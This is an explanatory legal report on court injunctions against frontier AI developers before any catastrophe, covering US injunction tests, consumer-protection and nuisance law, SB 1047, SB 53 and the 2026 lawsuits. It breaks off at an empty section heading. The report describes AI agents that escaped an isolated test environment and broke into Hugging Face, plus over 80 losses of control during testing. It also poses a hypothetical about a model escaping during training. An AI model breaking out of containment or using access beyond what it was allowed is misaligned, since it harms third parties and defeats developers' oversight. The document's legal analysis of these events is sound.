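# Court orders against AI developers before a catastrophe: imminent risk, unpublished safety plans and false safety claims

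## What an injunction is, and how AI developers came to face requests for one

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing a specific thing. A judge can fine a person or company that disobeys one for contempt of court, and can also jail a person. A court can grant an injunction before any injury has occurred. During 2026 Florida, eight other US states, California and a group of nonprofit organisations asked courts for injunctions against the companies that build the most capable AI systems, often called frontier developers. Some plaintiffs want the companies to change how they market a chatbot or test a model. Others want a judge to stop the companies from building more capable systems, because they fear a catastrophe such as a large cyberattack, a biological weapon or a loss of human control over the systems.

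Pre-harm enforcement is legal action brought before a system has caused the harm that the law aims to prevent. The law behind it is mostly American, and much of it, namely consumer-protection statutes and nuisance law, is older than AI. Since 2025, there have also been a few statutes written for frontier developers.

### Why plaintiffs ask for an order as well as money

An injunction is a court order that governs what a defendant does next. Most civil suits end in money instead. Damages compensate an injured person for a loss, while a civil penalty goes to the state for the breach of a statute and doesn't by itself order a change of conduct. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* covers a suit seeking both punitive damages and an injunction. The plaintiff, under the name Doe, says ChatGPT worsened the delusions of a user who now faces four felony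 counts over bomb threats and an assault. Doe wants the court to order OpenAI to stop providing therapy through ChatGPT, because the user is about to leave custody and Doe expects the same pattern to resume once he regains access.

Damages are a poor remedy for a catastrophe. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A large company could pay for harm near that threshold but not for harm far above it, when many of the people it owed would be dead. The prospect of damages also adds no further deterrence once the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns.

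The nonprofits' suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), makes this point by citing the amended registration statement that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed on 10 November 2026 ahead of its share sale. According to the complaint, Anthropic told investors in that statement that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Companies use such documents to list anything that could go wrong, so the passage is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but better evidence that nobody could pay for the harm if one happened.

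According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary of the statute's text, SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation and places its most extensive duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The fine for a single violation is therefore less than 0.2 percent of such a developer's yearly revenue.

If a judge grants an injunction and is wrong about the danger, the order stops work that would have hurt nobody, and the developer may never recover the lost time. The evidence is also thinner than in an ordinary suit, since the judge has to rely on a forecast of harm rather than on harm that has already happened. Courts therefore require a plaintiff to prove several things, including a good chance of winning, before they grant an injunction early in a case.

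### The kinds of order

Injunctions differ mainly in how long they last. A temporary restraining order is an emergency order that keeps the situation unchanged for days or weeks, until both sides can argue their case. In federal court it expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. A judge can sometimes grant one before hearing the other side.

A preliminary injunction, which Florida calls a temporary injunction, lasts while the court decides the case, which can take years. OpenAI has already faced one in a different kind of dispute. On 23 April 2026, a federal court in California barred it from using the name "io" for its hardware while a trademark suit continues. iyO's press release, *Federal Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI* (2026), reports that the court found iyO likely to succeed on its trademark claim. Federal judges are used to deciding such questions, and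 this one did not require the court to predict what an AI system would do.

A court grants a permanent injunction at the end of a case, as part of its judgment. WYSU (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in a copyright suit against Meta want one to stop further use of their works, as well as statutory damages and an order to destroy the infringing copies.

Besides an injunction, a court can issue a declaratory judgment or order abatement. A declaratory judgment states the parties' rights and duties but does not order anyone to act. A court could declare that a developer's published safety plan does not meet a statute's requirements and leave the company to fix it. Abatement is a court-ordered end to a public nuisance and can include repairing its effects. A factory that pollutes a river, for example, may have to stop the discharge and clean the bank.

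A court order can forbid conduct or require it. WPTV's *Florida attorney general seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Florida requested both in its motion. The order would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and approval, and require it to warn users of ChatGPT's risks each time they log in.

### Who can ask

A state attorney general sues on behalf of the state's people and need not have suffered a personal loss. In California, local prosecutors share some of this power. For example, the state's Attorney General and several county district attorneys sued together over the sale of magazine subscriptions. A federal agency can go to court where Congress has authorised it to. The obvious candidate for an AI case is the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices across most of the economy.

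A private party needs standing, the legal right to bring the case, which usually requires an injury of its own. This is hard to show when the suit is over a disaster that has not happened. The nonprofits argue that the danger has already harmed them. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports their claim that Irreplaceable Education Fund moved resources from other work to deal with AI risks.

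AI developers also seek injunctions themselves. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction to stop California's Attorney General from enforcing Assembly Bill 2013, a state law on disclosing training data.

### Three triggers

A trigger is a fact that a plaintiff must show before a court or regulator has power to act. Three triggers recur in the statutes and lawsuits on frontier AI.

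- A developer publishes no safety plan, meaning a written account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Suppose a company trains a model large enough to fall under SB 53 and posts nothing on its website.
- A developer publishes a plan and does not follow it, or makes some other false statement about safety. Suppose the plan promises outside testing before every release, and the company ships a model that no outsider has tested.
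- A developer is about to run a system that is likely to cause a disaster. Suppose its own tests show that a model breaks out of its test environment and attacks other computers, and the company plans to connect a stronger version to the internet next week.

Claims further down the list are harder to prove and can lead to more severe orders. Anyone can check whether a plan is on a company's website. To show that a company broke its plan, a plaintiff needs to know what happened inside the company, which usually requires a subpoena, a whistleblower or an admission. Proving imminent danger requires expert evidence about how a system will behave, which even the developer's own staff are often unsure about. If a company hasn't published a plan, a court need only order it to do so, while a finding of imminent danger could lead to a halt in development.

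### The Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), section 17200 and following of the state's Business and Professions Code, lets courts enjoin business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A plaintiff needs to show only one of the three. A practice that violates another statute can count as unlawful and so also violate the UCL. In *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, the California Attorney General combines a UCL claim with claims under two sections of the Civil Code to stop the distribution of computer code for 3D-printed guns. This matters for AI because the UCL can make an injunction available when a developer violates a statute that provides only for fines, unless that statute rules this out.

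A practice is fraudulent under the UCL if it is likely to deceive members of the public, whether or not the business meant to deceive them. "Unfair" is the vaguest category. It covers conduct that no statute forbids, and California courts have used more than one test for it, including one that weighs the harm to consumers against the practice's usefulness. Plaintiffs often claim that a practice is unlawful, unfair and fraudulent at once. In one suit described by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the plaintiffs make all three claims against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT in effect practises psychotherapy without a licence.

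The remedies under the UCL depend on who sues. A private plaintiff can win an injunction and restitution (the return of money or property) but not damages. Public prosecutors can also seek civil penalties. The title of the California Attorney General's complaint in an earlier case against two carmakers lists the remedies public prosecutors usually seek: *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief*.

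A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, such as health or safety. In California it has to affect a community or a considerable number of people. The law developed around physical things like smoke, blocked roads and polluted water, and plaintiffs now want to apply it to software. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes a suit in which the plaintiff argues that releasing ever more capable systems without adequate safety measures interferes with public rights in Hawaii. California's claim against OpenAI concerns testing before any release. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the damage unsafe tests could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs their value to society. Most of the dispute in such a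 case is over whether the interference is unreasonable, since almost any industry interferes with somebody. Nuisance law appeals to plaintiffs who fear a catastrophe because it covers a continuing condition and the danger it poses, and a judge can order the condition to end.

### From SB 1047 to the suits of 2026

Plaintiffs had asked a judge to stop AI development before the present wave of suits. On 28 June 2023, plaintiffs filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in California. Most of its opening claims concerned privacy, and they included a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The plaintiffs also cited experts who ranked the risks above those of the Manhattan Project. Courthouse News reported that they asked the court to temporarily freeze commercial access to the products and their development.

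California's legislature then passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety plans and allowed the Attorney General to sue over an imminent threat to public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. On 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety plan, forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and imposes fines for violating either requirement. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026.

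These statutes deal largely with paperwork and disclosure. An incident in July 2026 moved the argument towards court orders. According to City & State Pennsylvania (2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased one in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents (about 700, according to California's lawsuit). According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

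OpenAI does not deny that its agents did this, but it disagrees with California about what the incident means. California calls the attack entirely foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI called it "unprecedented", and its spokesman told the Associated Press that the state had singled out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). That reply may help OpenAI on the question of blame, but it helps less on future danger, where OpenAI's own words are close to the state's. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes the company describing the attack as a "warning shot" and as evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls when safeguards are lacking.

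The attack was not the only incident of its kind. OpenAI told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is the company's own count of these episodes, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

In early August, 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and told the company to keep all material on the intrusion, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported. Such a letter is not a court order, but it is a common first step towards a lawsuit. California opened a formal investigation in September. OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents on 16 September, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, and on Friday 25 September it announced that it had paused training of its most capable models. It said it would resume only when it was confident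 that it had additional safeguards in place. No judge had ordered the pause, so OpenAI could decide when to end it.

Florida asked for a court order the following Monday. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes the motion's claim that the companies "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", a reference to executives' public calls for regulation. The state filed the motion in its existing lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, which it had brought in June, before the Hugging Face attack, over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) describes this as the first such suit by a state. Other plaintiffs sued in the autumn, and Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*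 covers several of their suits.

| Date in 2026 | Plaintiff and court | What the plaintiff asks for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida, in a state court in Highlands County | Statutory, common-law and equitable relief against OpenAI and Altman | Florida Attorney General |
| 28 September | Florida, in the same case | A temporary injunction against new models without independent safeguards and approval, with limits on ChatGPT | WPTV |
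| October | Eight states, in courts across the country | Penalties, and a bar on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values | Hindustan Times |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits, in San Francisco Superior Court | A bar on systems more capable than the best that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division each had at filing, and on AI systems that conduct research towards them autonomously | EconoTimes |
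| 16 November | California, in San Francisco Superior Court | Injunctions, surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each OpenAI defendant | IBTimes UK |

Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to court records cited by Hindustan Times, and no court had yet ruled on California's claims.

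## What a court must find before it orders anything

A plaintiff who proves that an AI system is dangerous must still meet a legal test to win an injunction, and the test depends on the court and on who is suing. Federal courts use a four-part test. California and Florida have their own tests, and both states make it easier for a government than for a private group to get an early order, mainly by requiring less proof of harm from the government.

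### The four parts of the federal test

The federal test for a preliminary injunction comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The Navy was training crews off southern California to find submarines with active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and picks up the echo. Environmental groups argued that the pulses injured whales and dolphins and that federal law required the Navy to prepare an environmental impact statement first. A district judge let the training continue under six restrictions. The Navy challenged two of them, and the Supreme Court threw out both. One required crews to switch off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, and the other to cut its power by 75 percent in certain water conditions.

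Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a plaintiff must show four things:

1. The plaintiff is likely to win the case.
2. The plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later payment of money can't put right, if the court does nothing.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides favours the plaintiff.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

The first part requires the plaintiff to show that the defendant has probably broken a law. A group fails this part if it persuades the judge that a model is dangerous but can't identify a legal duty that the developer is breaching.

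The lower courts had held that a plaintiff with a strong legal case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The U.S. Supreme Court called that standard too lenient and required the plaintiff to show that irreparable harm was likely.

The third and fourth parts decided the case. Roberts weighed harm to an unknown number of animals that the plaintiffs studied and watched against leaving the fleet with badly trained submarine hunters. He relied on sworn statements from senior officers and gave their professional judgment great deference. An AI developer with defence contracts might try to use this part of the ruling, but because Roberts was deferring to military officers, the developer would probably need statements from the Pentagon as well as from its own executives.

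Roberts also let the Navy rely on predictions. The appeals court had dismissed the Navy's concerns as speculative because the Navy had never trained under the restrictions. Roberts replied that this is almost always so when a plaintiff wants to change what a defendant does. He added that the Navy did not have to wait until it could no longer train enough sailors before asking a court to lift the order, since "by then it may be too late". Plaintiffs who fear an AI catastrophe make the same argument against waiting, but they must first show that the harm is likely.

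### Why "likely" is the hard part

Suppose an expert believes there is a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years, spread evenly over the decade. Suppose also that a trial would end in two years. A preliminary injunction protects the plaintiff only until the trial ends, so the relevant risk is about 2 percent. A 2 percent chance of mass deaths isn't likely in the ordinary sense of the word, though many people would consider it intolerable. A judge considers the number of possible deaths when balancing the hardships, but a plaintiff who can't show likely harm has already failed the test by then. Lawyers disagree about whether a very large harm can make up for a small probability.

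The plaintiff must also show that harm is likely despite the defendant's precautions. In the sonar case, the U.S. Supreme Court faulted the district judge for not reconsidering the danger in light of the four restrictions the Navy had accepted, including a ban on sonar within 12 miles of the coast. A developer can similarly argue that a frightening test result came from a model without its usual safeguards, and that the plaintiff must show what will happen with the safeguards on.

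One passage in the opinion gives plaintiffs an argument by analogy, though it doesn't lower the standard. Roberts thought it relevant that the Navy was not starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment". It had used sonar in those waters for 40 years without one documented injury to a marine mammal. A developer that trains a model stronger than any before it has no such history. However, Roberts was discussing a statute that makes federal agencies gather information about environmental damage before they act, and it doesn't bind private developers.

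Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, described a "sliding scale" on which a plaintiff who is very likely to win can obtain an order with weaker proof of harm. She did not read the majority as rejecting it. The federal appeals court for California and other western states kept a version of the scale in Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell (2011). Under that version, a plaintiff who raises only serious questions about the law can still obtain an order if the hardships tip sharply in its favour. But the plaintiff must also show that irreparable harm is likely, so this version is little help to one who can show only a low probability of disaster.

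Plaintiffs can instead rely on a smaller harm, such as an intrusion into an outside company's computers, which is much easier to predict than a mass-casualty attack. OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control during testing, which is good evidence that another will happen, though most of them may have hurt nobody. But a smaller harm usually justifies a narrower order. In the sonar case, the plaintiffs claimed that the Navy had to write an environmental impact statement. Roberts found no basis for stopping the Navy's training in the meantime, since a judge could order the Navy to write the statement. By the same reasoning, a missing safety plan would probably not justify a halt in AI training.

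### Permanent injunctions and federal agencies

A plaintiff who wins at trial in federal court is not automatically entitled to an injunction. In eBay v. MercExchange (2006), a jury had found that eBay infringed a valid patent, and the appeals court applied a general rule that an injunction follows such a finding except in rare cases. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and required the patent holder to show that its injury was irreparable, that money damages were inadequate, that the balance of hardships favoured an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest.

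A plaintiff in an AI case could therefore prove a violation and receive only damages or a declaration. Money is plainly inadequate for mass deaths, so the second requirement is easy to meet. The first is harder to meet before a catastrophe, because the eBay test requires an injury that the plaintiff "has suffered". Roberts later wrote in the sonar case that the tests for preliminary and permanent injunctions are essentially the same, except that a plaintiff must have won the case to get a permanent one. This suggests that likely future harm can be enough for a permanent injunction too.

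Federal agencies generally face the same four-part test. In Starbucks v. McKinney (2024), the National Labor Relations Board had obtained a preliminary injunction under an easier two-step test. JD Supra's *The Supreme Court Adopts a Uniform Standard for Section 10(j) Injunctions* reports that eight justices rejected that test and held that the four parts apply unless Congress has clearly commanded otherwise. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented in part. According to Law360's *U.S. High Court Finds Winter Test Appropriate For NLRB Injunctive Relief* (2024), she thought the majority had ignored half of the inquiry in Hecht Co. v. Bowles, an older case on agency injunctions.

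Under the ruling, a statute can still set a different test if it does so clearly. The Federal Trade Commission Act requires a judge to weigh the equities and the Commission's likelihood of success, and it doesn't mention irreparable harm. The Commission can argue that this wording is the clear command that the labour board's statute lacked.

### California's rule for governments

California courts ordinarily decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction by considering two questions together: whether the plaintiff would suffer more from a refusal than the defendant would from an order, and whether the plaintiff has a reasonable probability of winning. The California Supreme Court restated this test in *Robbins v. Superior Court* (1985). A government can get an injunction more easily under a rule that Chief Justice Bird set out in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983).

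IT Corporation ran a hazardous-waste site under a county permit. The trial judge read the permit as covering geothermal waste, pesticide containers and little else. The county's planning director testified that about 66 percent of the waste over a two-month period came from other industries. After nine days of hearings, the judge ordered the company to stop accepting unauthorised waste. The company appealed, arguing that the judge had not weighed the hardship to each side. The county argued that it did not need to show any actual harm.

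Bird took something from each side. The rule applies when a government sues to stop a violation of a law that specifically provides for injunctions, and it works in this order:

1. The government shows a reasonable probability that it will win.
2. The judge then presumes that the possible harm to the public outweighs the possible harm to the defendant.
3. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.
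4. If the defendant succeeds, the judge compares the actual harms to the two sides, and also considers how certain the government's victory is.

The presumption exists because lawmakers who ban an activity and authorise injunctions against it have already decided that it causes significant public harm and that an injunction may be the best protection. But Bird refused to make the presumption conclusive, because lawmakers can't foresee every defendant. An earlier appeal court had made it conclusive, though only for governments that made a "clear showing" of a violation. She rejected that requirement too, because it would have made the government prove nearly its whole case before trial.

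IT Corporation failed at the third step because, although it stood to lose substantial revenue, it could still process the waste that its permit allowed. A developer that could keep selling its existing products during a halt in training would face the same objection. If the company had shown grave harm, the court could have ruled either way. A judge may grant an order that would do more harm than it prevents if the violation is fairly clear. A judge may also refuse an order to a government that will probably win if the order would do far more damage than it prevents.

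The rule is an imperfect fit for SB 53, California's AI law. A prosecutor who wants an injunction over a breach of SB 53 would probably have to rely on the Unfair Competition Law, and it isn't settled whether its general power to grant injunctions creates the presumption. In People ex rel. Herrera v. Stender (2012), an appeal court upheld a preliminary injunction under the Unfair Competition Law without discussing Bird's rule.

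### An injunction against a whole business model

The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2020) shows how much a government can obtain under this rule. A 2019 statute, Assembly Bill 5, presumed workers were employees unless the hiring company proved otherwise on three points. The statute also expressly allowed the Attorney General and some city attorneys to seek injunctions. They sued Uber and Lyft, which treated their drivers as independent contractors. More than 311,000 people drove for Uber in California in 2019, and about 305,000 for Lyft over a similar period. On 10 August 2020 a San Francisco judge ordered both companies to stop misclassifying their drivers while the case continued.

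The companies had asked the judge to wait for, among other things, a ballot measure that would exempt them. In its *Order on People's Motion*, the San Francisco Superior Court refused, noting that the statute had already been in force for more than seven months. A developer that is already breaking a state law could expect a similar answer if it asks a judge to wait for Congress to regulate AI.

On appeal, the companies argued that the order would force them to rebuild their businesses, with new payroll systems, fewer drivers and higher prices. They also argued that it was a mandatory injunction, meaning one that requires a defendant to act. California courts grant those before trial only when the plaintiff's right is clear. The California Court of Appeal said it didn't need to decide whether the injunction was mandatory, because a judge can consider the cost of compliance when comparing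 harms. It assumed that the harm to the companies was grave but still upheld the order, because the state looked close to certain to win and the companies had known since a 2018 ruling that they would probably have to change.

The judges also quoted Ginsburg's sliding scale and wrote that it captures the essence of California law. A plaintiff in a California court can therefore make up for weaker proof of harm with a stronger legal case, to a degree that federal courts do not allow.

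Plaintiffs suing AI developers should not expect the same result from a weaker statute. Assembly Bill 5 gave the trial judge a short test that earlier court decisions had already explained, and the judge found an "overwhelming likelihood" that the state would win. No court has yet explained SB 53 in that way. An order can also fail because of its wording. In *People v. Maplebear Inc.*, a similar case against the grocery-delivery company Instacart, the California Court of Appeal reversed the injunction because it was too vague.

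Even the successful order had no effect for months, long enough for a developer to finish a training run. The trial judge suspended it for ten days, and the appeal court then suspended it until the appeal was over. Voters approved the companies' ballot measure on 3 November, before either company had to comply.

### Florida's test

A private plaintiff who wants a temporary injunction in Florida must show that it is substantially likely to win, that irreparable harm is likely, that money would not be an adequate remedy, and that the order would serve the public interest. A government has less to prove when it seeks an injunction to enforce its police power (its general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare). In Ware v. Polk County (2005), a Florida appeal court held that the judge in such a case presumes irreparable harm and disregards the possibility of another remedy. The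 government must still show that it is substantially likely to win and that the order would serve the public interest.

Florida's consumer-protection statute allows the Attorney General to seek an injunction against anyone who has violated it, is violating it or is likely to violate it. This helps the state with its requests about warnings to ChatGPT's users, because consumer-protection law ordinarily covers misleading or missing warnings. The request to bar new models is harder to support because, although the state can ask the judge to presume harm from a violation of the statute, it must first show that building a model probably violates a law.

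### When the defendant has already stopped

A company that is sued can stop the disputed conduct and then argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Federal courts call this voluntary cessation. In United States v. W.T. Grant Co. (1953), the government sued over a man who sat on the boards of competing companies, and he resigned after the suits began. The Supreme Court held that his resignations did not end the cases, because otherwise a defendant could resume the conduct once the court dismissed the suit.

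But the government still did not get its injunction. The Supreme Court let the trial judge's refusal stand because he had reasonably found no real danger that the wrong would recur. A plaintiff must show such a danger, not just a mere possibility, to win an injunction, even though a defendant who wants to end the case has to show that there is no reasonable expectation of recurrence. In assessing the danger, the judge can consider how sincere the defendant's promise to comply is, how effectively the defendant has stopped, and sometimes how serious the past violations were.

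In Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw (2000), the Supreme Court clarified that a defendant who stops the challenged conduct can end the case only by proving it is "absolutely clear" that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to recur. Laidlaw had repeatedly discharged more mercury into a South Carolina river than its permit allowed. After the company came into substantial compliance, the trial judge imposed a civil penalty of $405,800 but refused an injunction. Laidlaw then closed the plant and argued that the case was over. The Supreme Court sent the question of whether Laidlaw had met the standard back to the lower courts.

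A pause in AI training, such as the one OpenAI announced in September 2026, is easier to reverse than closing a plant. The developer keeps its chips, staff and unfinished model, and can resume within days. A pause therefore probably won't end a suit, at least in a court that follows the federal rule. It can still defeat a request for a preliminary injunction, because the plaintiff will struggle to show that a paused training run is likely to cause harm before trial.

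### One training run and two plaintiffs

Suppose California had a statute requiring any developer whose model has escaped from a test environment to have an outside laboratory check its repairs before it trains a stronger model. The statute expressly authorises injunctions. Northgate, an invented company, has logs showing two escapes. It has not hired a laboratory, and in three weeks it will begin a five-month training run. A trial is eighteen months away.

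The Attorney General sues in state court. A private group, assumed here to have standing and a claim under the same statute, sues in federal court. Both ask the judge to stop the run and file the same logs and expert report. Their expert estimates a 3 percent chance that the new model will escape during the run and kill at least a thousand people. Northgate's expert puts the chance below 0.1 percent. A halt would cost Northgate $200 million, but Northgate could keep selling its existing products.

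The Attorney General probably wins. The logs and the missing laboratory report make a violation reasonably probable, so the judge presumes that the public would suffer more than Northgate. Northgate would lose a lot of money, but it could keep running the rest of its business, as IT Corporation could. The judge can stop the run until a laboratory has checked the repairs, without deciding which expert is right.

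The private group probably loses, because its own expert puts the chance of a thousand deaths at only 3 percent. A federal judge who follows the four-part test would refuse the order for lack of likely harm, even though the group is just as likely to win on the law and the deaths would be irreparable. The balance of hardships might also have favoured the group, since a 3 percent chance of a thousand deaths is an expected loss of 30 lives.

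The group would have a better chance in a California court. The judge would weigh the 3 percent estimate against the $200 million, and a strong legal claim could partly make up for a weak showing of harm. The group might also argue that training without the check is itself a harm, because it deprives the public of information that the statute promised. The California Court of Appeal (2023) considered a similar argument in Tulare Lake Canal Co. v. Stratford, where a private company wanted to halt a water pipeline until a public utility had carried out an environmental review. The trial judge had refused, partly because nothing showed how the pipeline would harm the public in the meantime. Perkins Coie's *Preliminary Injunctions in CEQA Cases* reports that the appeal court vacated the refusal and told the judge to reconsider. That case concerned a public body's duty to study a project before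 approving it, so a court might not apply it to a private developer.

The two plaintiffs would still face different costs. California law generally requires a private party that wins a preliminary injunction to post security for the defendant's losses in case the order turns out to be wrong, but it exempts the state. If the judge set the security anywhere near $200 million, few nonprofits could afford it.

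The Attorney General's advantage shrinks if the facts change. If Northgate proves that a five-month delay would bankrupt it, the presumption no longer decides the matter, and the state has to defend the 3 percent estimate, though its strong legal case still counts. If there is no such statute and the state sues for public nuisance instead, the estimate matters from the start, because the state has to show that the training run unreasonably interferes with public safety. It can't show a reasonable probability of winning without persuading the judge that the danger is real.

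## How SB 1047 set out the triggers, and what was removed before the veto

SB 1047 put all three triggers into one bill two years before the suits of 2026. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, and California's legislature amended it ten times before passing it at the end of August. Governor Newsom vetoed it, so no court ever applied it. Changes to its enforcement clause, section 22606, show how lawmakers and developers bargained over when a state may act before anyone is hurt. In the spring versions, a court could fine a developer that had harmed nobody but had little power to issue an injunction against it. In the version that reached Newsom, a court could issue an injunction against such a developer but generally could not fine it.

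### The duties behind the clause

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. According to Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin’* (2024), a law firm's summary, no model then in existence had used that much computing power. Lawmakers wanted to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

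The final, or enrolled, text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to write a safety plan before training began, follow it as written and publish a copy. The developer could redact the published copy only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the Attorney General could ask to see the full version. If the plan changed materially, the developer had 30 days to publish the new one.

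Section 22607 of SB 1047 forbade false or materially misleading statements about the safety plan only if they also violated other state law, such as the Unfair Competition Law. The bill therefore didn't outlaw any misleading claim that had previously been lawful. It did give the Attorney General another set of remedies and employees an anonymous way to report such statements inside the company.

Section 22606 used the phrase "an imminent risk or threat to public safety", which the bill didn't define. The Attorney General had to show a violation as well as the risk. The obvious violation to allege was using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But the rule against this exempted training and "reasonable evaluation", so for a model still being trained or evaluated, the state would have had to rely on the developer's general duty of reasonable care.

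An OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. Had SB 1047 been in force, California could have argued that testing a model with hacking skills in a poorly isolated environment wasn't reasonable evaluation, or that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI would probably have replied that the attack caused nothing close to a critical harm, and the state would have had to show that the testing created an unreasonable risk of such harm.

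### The enforcement clause before August

The California Legislature's 8 April 2024 text of SB 1047 required the Attorney General to sue if there was reasonable cause to believe that a developer was violating the law. A judge could then grant an injunction or order the developer to delete the model and its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds), but only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A separate paragraph allowed an order for a full shutdown and did not repeat that condition. Fines didn't depend on harm, and could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one.

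By 5 June the California Legislature had given the Attorney General discretion over whether to sue. The new text specified that death or bodily harm, harm to property, or theft of property would justify an injunction, and it kept imminent risk as the alternative. The fine was now a percentage of the cost of the computing power used in training, and a court could not impose it for violations before 2026.

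The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 1047* (2024), read the harm condition as covering shutdown orders and damages as well as injunctions. It listed the civil penalty separately, without the condition. This was odd for a bill meant to prevent harm, because a developer that spent $100 million on computing power and never wrote a plan could have owed the state $10 million, but a judge would have had no clear power to order it to write one.

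The Assembly amended the bill again on 3 July. According to Foley & Lardner, the amended bill would have let a court order a developer to modify a model, not only to shut it down or delete it. If a model is dangerous in one respect, such as giving detailed help with pathogens, an order to modify it lets the developer keep the rest of the product running.

### What Anthropic asked for in July

In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as written but would if lawmakers made the changes it listed. It objected mainly that the state could seek large penalties over the quality of a safety plan when nobody had been harmed. Under the July text, a plan had to provide "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, and developers had to consider guidance that state agencies hadn't yet written.

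Anthropic would have removed the power to judge a plan's contents before a catastrophe. It would also have abolished the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state agency that was to advise the Attorney General and issue guidance. The company asked lawmakers to limit pre-harm enforcement to three situations:

- A developer fails to develop, publish or implement a safety plan, whose contents are up to the developer.
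- A developer makes materially false statements about its plan.
- There is an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.

These are close to the triggers in later statutes and lawsuits. The letter is slightly inconsistent about them, because its summary limits pre-harm enforcement to "honesty and transparency", while its detailed list of amendments also includes imminent risk. Anthropic gave no separate reason for keeping that trigger. It may have seemed too obvious to need one, since few people would defend a law that made the state wait while a disaster unfolded.

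The word "implement" also gives the state more power than the summary suggests. If a company promises to stop training when a model passes a certain test, a judge enforcing implementation can decide whether the company has kept that promise and order it to stop. Because the company chooses what to promise, it could avoid this by promising very little. Anthropic's answer was to make a developer share liability if a defect in its plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, even if a criminal had misused its model.

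Anthropic also objected to deletion as a remedy, because it could destroy a model that had taken enormous time and money to build. It proposed "Full Securing" instead, which would require the developer to delete all but a minimal number of copies of the weights and guard the rest to a high standard. The developer would then still have its model if a judge had made a mistake, but a dangerous model would also continue to exist, and the public would depend on the developer's security.

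### What changed in August

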